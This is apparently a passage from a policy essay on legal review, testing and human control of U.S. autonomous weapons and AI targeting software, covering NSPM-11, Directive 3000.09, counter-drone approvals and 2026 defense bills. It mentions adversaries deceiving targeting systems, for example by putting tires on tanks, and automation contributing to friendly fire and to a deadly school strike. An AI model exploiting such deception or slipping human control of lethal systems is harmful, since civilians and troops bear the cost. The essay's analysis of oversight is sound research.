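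Wood and Hamilton's proposal would help less with the tires. An adviser at a company's headquarters cannot shorten a 5-day test, though good planning might ensure the right test is ready when the troops need it. Because the scheme is voluntary, the companies that most need advice may not ask for it. The military would also need a different lawyer to sign the final opinion, since an adviser who had helped shape a weapon would be partly reviewing their own work.

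When the testing workforce is cut, troops can receive weapons that are less well understood. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that a government watchdog found that, because of workforce reductions, weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. If nobody records a shortfall, the reviewing lawyer cannot write a restriction to deal with it.

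Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in its *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that the real obstacles to adopting military AI are "sclerotic bureaucracies," slow acquisition and military cultures that resist change. He does not blame legal review or testing, and he calls it a fallacy to think that policies or "hand-wringing about ethics" are holding adoption back. He gives no figures for this either. His view is compatible with McKee and Colclough's, because an office that has to write every opinion can itself be a bureaucratic obstacle.

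Scharre gives a stronger example of what can happen when operators do not understand a weapon. In 2003 the Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. People were "in the loop" both times, but the automation contributed to their misunderstanding of how the system worked. After the second incident, the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. A similar accident with a hastily updated drone could delay the troops for longer than the tests would have.

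A legal review can help prevent such accidents if its findings reach the people who use the weapon. Buchan describes review as a "dyadic process," in which the reviewer also informs the commander. His example is an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn these results into a checklist for the commander, who knows the actual ground and weather. For the tire update, even a one-day check could produce a note that the testers had tried the software in open country but not near farms. Without that note, the commander might not find out about the trailers until the drone had hit one.

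### The order to revise Directive 3000.09

The Trump administration's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, accuses previous administrations of imposing "undue bureaucracy" on military AI. It gives the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and requires a yearly review of the directive. It also calls for rigorous testing and gives defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods.

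NSPM-11 does not mention legal review of weapons, which other directives require. A new version of 3000.09 could therefore shorten or abolish senior review without removing the lawyers' role. But the order also requires the Secretary to align all relevant policies with its aims, which might later affect those directives too. Wood and Hamilton think the senior review is under the most time pressure. The update could relieve that pressure directly, but it would not speed up the tests.

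On June 12, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Hegseth (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by restricting American access to its bases or airspace. An enemy would then have a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. An enemy who can make a tank look harmless, as in the tire scenario, may also find a way to make an allied truck look like a tank.

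Gallego asked six questions, including how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff assigned to reducing civilian harm. He wanted answers by June 26. The Pentagon had not yet published an update, so Gallego was objecting to what it might contain, and above all to the 90-day deadline.

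The deadline passed without a published update. In September, Democratic senators sought an investigation into AI errors in military operations. They were concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it effectively, according to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth did change some approval procedures that autumn for weapons that defend American bases and other domestic sites against drones. In a memo of September 28, he told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). If an official does not act on a request within 30 days, the unit that made it must notify the Secretary's office, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026).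 Officials who deny a request must give their reasons in writing to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

The memo also prohibits the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This resembles the Army's rule on when a modified weapon needs a new legal opinion, but a safety review covers hazards, not the law of war. Hegseth wanted to cut the time for an "authority to operate," the permission to run software on military networks, from months to days or weeks. This is an official indication of how long that approval takes, but not of how long legal review takes.

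Hegseth issued a corrected version on November 5. According to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), Pentagon components must now send completed legal reviews to the department's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The September version had named a deputy general counsel instead and given that lawyer a part in coordinating "a fielding review," a line the correction removed. Components must still complete legal reviews, and the reported changes affect where they send them but not the legal questions they must answer.

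The memo may still make lawyers work faster. Officials must now record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction," and a lawyer who asks for another week of tests could cause such a delay. The memo is less likely to affect senior review, because operator-supervised base defenses were already exempt from that review.

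## Proposals to require meaningful human control

Unlike the bans that Dunlap opposed, a requirement of meaningful human control would let armies field autonomous weapons as long as people kept enough control over them. Major Jason DiNapoli (2026), an Army judge advocate, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Defense Department should adopt this requirement for all AI that helps it develop, select or attack targets.

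### DiNapoli's proposal

The "loop" in the title comes from "human in the loop," the usual phrase for a person who takes part in a machine's decisions. DiNapoli wants officials to stop using the phrase because it shows only that someone is present. For example, C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, has an operator who authorizes it to fire. The operator has so little time to react that some critics consider operators like this out of the loop altogether.

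The phrase "meaningful human control" also draws attention away from designers. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

DiNapoli would ask instead whether humans have meaningful control of a system, which they generally do if "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes." How much someone must understand depends on their job. A soldier can fire a mortar without knowing Newton's physics, but the Army would hesitate to issue a mortar whose designers did not know how it worked.

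DiNapoli accepts extensive testing as a way to understand an AI system when nobody can trace how it reaches its results. Kepler similarly described how the planets move decades before Newton explained why. Buchan is more doubtful about good test results that engineers cannot explain. The comparison with Kepler is also weak in war because an enemy, unlike a planet, may change its behavior to mislead the system, for example by putting tires on its tanks.

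People can exercise control by designing and testing a system, by operating it, or by supervising it, and if they do less of one, they must do more of the others. DiNapoli compares this to a father walking in a park with his own child and a neighbor's. He has taught his own child to stop at the road, so a spoken reminder is enough, but he stays close to the neighbor's child in case he has to grab the child's hand. Similarly, a commander could leave a thoroughly tested drone alone but would have to watch a less tested one.

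A human need not supervise every shot. Someone overseeing a drone swarm might learn only afterward that a few drones had attacked the wrong targets, and then correct the rest. DiNapoli likens this to using a microwave to make popcorn, where nobody controls each kernel but anyone can stop it when the popcorn starts to burn. But a swarm's first mistakes may kill people before the supervisor can intervene.

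DiNapoli's proposed requirement of meaningful human control would cover more than Directive 3000.09, which applies to weapons. In a 2020 Pentagon technology demonstration, a ground station called TITAN compiled data from many sources, a program called Prometheus found threats in the data and produced coordinates, and another called FIRESTORM matched targets with weapons. Michael Meier has pointed out that the directive governs none of the three because they are not weapon systems. DiNapoli would apply the requirement to all three, but does not argue for applying it to AI for logistics or training.

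A strike in the 2026 war with Iran suggests why targeting software matters. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. Technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed outdated information in Maven, a system that analyzes intelligence and evaluates targets. The school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. If Baker is right, no legal review of the missile could have found the fault. DiNapoli's rule would at least have applied to the software, though a person who understood the software perfectly could still have missed an outdated entry.

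### One attack under several standards

The term "meaningful human control" entered the international talks through a 2014 briefing paper by Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews. DiNapoli compares the definitions proposed by Article 36, the ICRC, CNAS and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns for limits on military robots.

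| Version | What it requires | Must someone be able to intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | Full awareness of the target area and time to deliberate about the target | Yes |
| Article 36 (the group) | Predictable technology, accurate information, timely judgment and accountability | Yes |
| ICRC | Predictability, supervision, an operator who understands the weapon, and limits on its tasks, targets and surroundings | Yes |
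| CNAS | Informed decisions, enough information to judge lawfulness, a tested weapon and trained operators | No |
| DiNapoli | The ability to understand and shape the system's outcomes | No |

Suppose a commander sends an attack drone into desert where reconnaissance has found only enemy tanks. Tests have shown that the drone recognizes tanks reliably in such terrain. It has no radio link, since the enemy would jam one, and it shuts itself down after 30 minutes. The commander knows all this and reasonably concludes that the attack is lawful.

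The attack could meet the American standard of appropriate levels of human judgment. The commander made an informed decision, and the automatic shutdown keeps the attack within the intended time, as the directive requires. But the attack fails ICRAC's standard, because nobody can call the drone off. If a bus full of refugees drove into the area after ten minutes, the commander would have to rely on the software to recognize it.

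Under DiNapoli's definition the attack would probably pass, because the testers and the commander understood the drone and limited what it could do. DiNapoli rejects a general duty to be able to intervene, partly because it conflicts with what states already do. At least 30 countries have autonomous or semi-autonomous defensive weapons. This is good evidence that governments have not accepted such a duty, but it doesn't show that they would be wrong to accept one for a drone that hunts tanks.

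DiNapoli's version is close to American practice, and according to the article the Pentagon already applies it, "albeit in a disjointed form." But American diplomats reject the word "control." In a 2018 paper they repeatedly wrote of "manual control," which DiNapoli considers too narrow a reading of the word. In 2024 they said the key issue was whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and DiNapoli asks how a state could ensure that except through control.

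The two standards differ more over targeting software. In another of DiNapoli's examples, an intelligence analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets in an area. She words the request carefully, but the platform's developers do not understand how it produces its answers. DiNapoli concludes that nobody has meaningful control of the system. If a pilot then bombed those ten targets with ordinary bombs, Directive 3000.09 would not apply.

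### The freedom not to fire

DiNapoli expects that AI may sometimes judge distinction and proportionality better than people do, and does not base the case for human control on machine error. DiNapoli instead imagines an autonomous Reaper drone following enemy fighters through a city. The fighters have left a crowded street for a quieter one and are a block from a clearing with no civilians when the drone fires, killing several bystanders. The attack may well be lawful, since the drone waited for the crowd to thin and the deaths may not have been excessive, but a person might have waited until the fighters reached the clearing.

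The example supports a stricter rule than DiNapoli's. If the drone's designers understood it and deliberately programmed it to follow the law, they had shaped its outcomes, so their control could be meaningful under DiNapoli's rule even though the drone fired early. Only a person watching, or a programmer who had thought of this situation, could have made it wait.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, develop the moral argument much further. They accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may be more precise than people and better at following the law. But they object that the law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets without obliging them to. A soldier who finds an enemy conscript asleep under a tree may lawfully shoot him or walk away. Shany and Shereshevsky regard this freedom to hold back as fundamental to human dignity, and they fear that autonomous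 weapons would systematically use all the force the law allows.

Better test results cannot answer this objection, but programmers might partly answer it by programming the Reaper to wait for an empty street whenever it is likely to reach one soon. Commanders already issue rules of engagement that are stricter than the law. But such an instruction covers a class of cases, and still nobody looks at the particular conscript under the tree. The objection is much weaker when the target is an unstaffed radar station. And if a machine did kill fewer civilians, more civilians would die if a human had to make the choice.

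Shany and Shereshevsky find some legal support for human control in the general principles of the law of war, and more in human rights law. In combat, the law of war usually prevails over human rights law because lawyers give priority to the body of law written more specifically for the situation. Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that human rights law might take priority on this question, which nobody anticipated when states codified the law of war. The United States is unlikely to agree, since it has repeatedly told the UN that the law of war already provides the framework for these weapons.

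In her 2016 article "A Meaningful Floor for 'Meaningful Human Control,'" Crootof took a different view of how such a requirement should relate to existing law. She saw some benefit in the term's vagueness, because governments that disagree about details can still support it. But she wanted the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to serve as a minimum. Human control could add to those rules but could not excuse a breach of them, so a state could not defend an indiscriminate attack by pointing out that an officer had approved it. She also argued that governments should not put human control first where this would weaken the protection of civilians. Her view would therefore be hard to reconcile with Shany and Shereshevsky's position if machines became clearly safer for civilians than human soldiers are.

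Requiring meaningful human control had support inside military institutions before DiNapoli's article. In 2019 Air University, the Air Force's center for professional education, published *Taming Killer Robots*, in which Adam Cook tried to give the standard a workable meaning. Neither Cook's paper nor DiNapoli's article is official policy, but both show that support for a control rule extends beyond campaigners who want to ban the weapons.

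### Bryan Jack's defense of existing law

Major Bryan Jack, who advises an Army headquarters on national security law, thinks no new rule is needed. His post in the Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* came from the same May 2025 symposium as the tire scenario. Engineers there acknowledged that they did not yet fully understand how future autonomous weapons would reach lethal decisions. None would say how accurate such weapons should be, even in ten to fifteen years. Jack accepts that the weapons will be imperfect but argues that the law of war already governs them.

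The law supports Jack on this point. It does not require perfection of soldiers or ordinary bombs, and an attack can be lawful even if it kills someone by mistake. But Jack also says that existing law is already ensuring the appropriate use of autonomous weapons and AI targeting in current wars. The post lists Israel's Harpy, Russia's Lancet-3, the Azerbaijani drones that knocked out much of Armenia's air defense in 2020, and the Gospel, an Israeli program that recommends targets. Jack infers that calls for restrictions have failed at least partly because states have generally used such weapons lawfully.

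That inference is weak. The examples show that armies use the weapons, but Jack cites no investigations or casualty figures to show that this use is lawful. For Libya, the post refers only to a UN panel's allegation that forces there used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2. The Gospel is not a weapon, and people decide whether to act on its recommendations. Governments may also have failed to agree on restrictions for reasons unrelated to the weapons' record. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few states that don't want to limit their options can prevent a treaty.

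Jack also points to landmines, which the US Law of War Manual treats as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Governments have written detailed rules for mines but have never banned all of them. Jack takes this as evidence that armies keep useful weapons despite humanitarian objections, and thinks more capable weapons need no comparable rules. But the rules for mines also show that many governments found the general law insufficient for a weapon that attacks without an operator.

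Jack particularly opposes the ICRC's proposals. The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and would limit the number of attacks each weapon could make. It would also keep the weapons out of densely populated areas and require either effective human intervention or a self-destruct function. In its 2021 position, it called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict.

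The ICRC's limit on targets would rule out some lawful attacks. A house is not military by nature, but it becomes a lawful target if snipers fire from it. Enemy soldiers are also lawful targets, though they are not objects. Jack criticizes "Pacing China," an otherwise sympathetic article in the *Military Law Review*, for considering only weapons that attack objects, because this lends some credence to the ICRC's limit. Jack would instead build the limit into weapons as a setting that commanders could turn on when they needed it.

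A setting would preserve more military options, but it would leave civilians dependent on the commander's choice. The best example in Jack's post, Azerbaijan's success against air defense systems, also fits the ICRC's limit on targets because those systems are military by nature. It is therefore little evidence of whether a drone could lawfully pick out snipers in a house.

### What a rule would cost in time

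DiNapoli would put the requirement for meaningful human control in Pentagon AI policy, but does not say which office would check compliance or how long the checks would take. The delay to fielding would depend on the stage at which the requirement applied.

If the Pentagon wrote a requirement for meaningful human control into its design standards, engineers might have to include an abort command and a log of why the software chose each target. This could add months to the development of a new weapon, and more if engineers had to refit an old one. After that, an update would need only a check that these features still worked. In the tire example, testers could probably run that check during the five days already set aside.

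A rule applied in legal review could delay every substantial update. The reviewing lawyer already needs most of the relevant evidence, but would also have to decide how much understanding is enough. DiNapoli considers the flexibility of "meaningful" an advantage and compares it to the "reasonable person" standard in tort law. Courts have worked out what is reasonable over many cases, but a lawyer reviewing one of the first weapons under a new standard would have no precedents and might ask for more tests to be safe. Reviewing targeting software as well would add more work for the Army office that McKee and Colclough call a single point of failure.

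Requiring human approval for each attack would hardly delay fielding, but it could slow the fighting. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to examine a target and approve an attack. That matters little for one drone, but for 60 drones with separate targets, a single operator would need 20 minutes, and 20 operators would need one minute. A 20-second approval would come too late to stop a mortar round that lands in ten seconds, and a drone that needs approval cannot attack while the enemy jams its radio. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument tends to support this kind of rule, because a person can choose restraint only if a person is deciding whether to attack.

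A commander could also exercise some control before launch. At the symposium, one expert described studies of a "dial" that would set whether a weapon should risk attacking the wrong thing or missing a real target. Turning the dial would take moments, but testers would first have to establish what the weapon does at each setting.

### The proposals in Congress

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a version of the rule into its draft of the annual defense bill, mostly as design standards. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or stop it. The system must have fail-safes that allow manual control, and must record the data and logic behind its choice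 of targets. The desert drone without a radio link might therefore meet the current directive but fail the committee's version.

The text came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy," with "continuous and rigorous human oversight." The committee's Republican majority accepted this approach and also took substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

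The committee's draft would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish senior review by rewriting the directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that Kelly's provision would block the removal of people from the "kill chain," effectively overriding the White House order to update the directive. That may overstate the provision's effect, because the directive has never required a person to approve each shot, and the committee kept the directive's central phrase. The draft contains one absolute prohibition, on using AI or autonomous technology for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

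The draft could also delay fielding. It would make the Pentagon's office of operational testing responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. If Congress approved both, the office would have to do more testing with far less money.

The House bill comes closer to addressing DiNapoli's concern about targeting software. It includes an amendment requiring the Pentagon to update its policy on AI that supports or recommends decisions about the use of force, including the development of targets, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. In a July Just Security article, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed Congress's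 attention to the subject but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. In *Questions for Congress*, published on the same site in November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out what lawmakers should ask defense officials about AI targeting.

The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The Senate committee had approved its version by 18 to 9, with Kelly voting against the whole bill because of its cost and his distrust of the administration. A later motion to bring that version to the Senate floor failed, according to POGO, a government watchdog group. In September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a common text. They had still not passed one on November 17, when former congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged them to do so in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. If the final text omits the Senate's provisions, the Pentagon will remain free to decide what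 "appropriate levels of human judgment" means.
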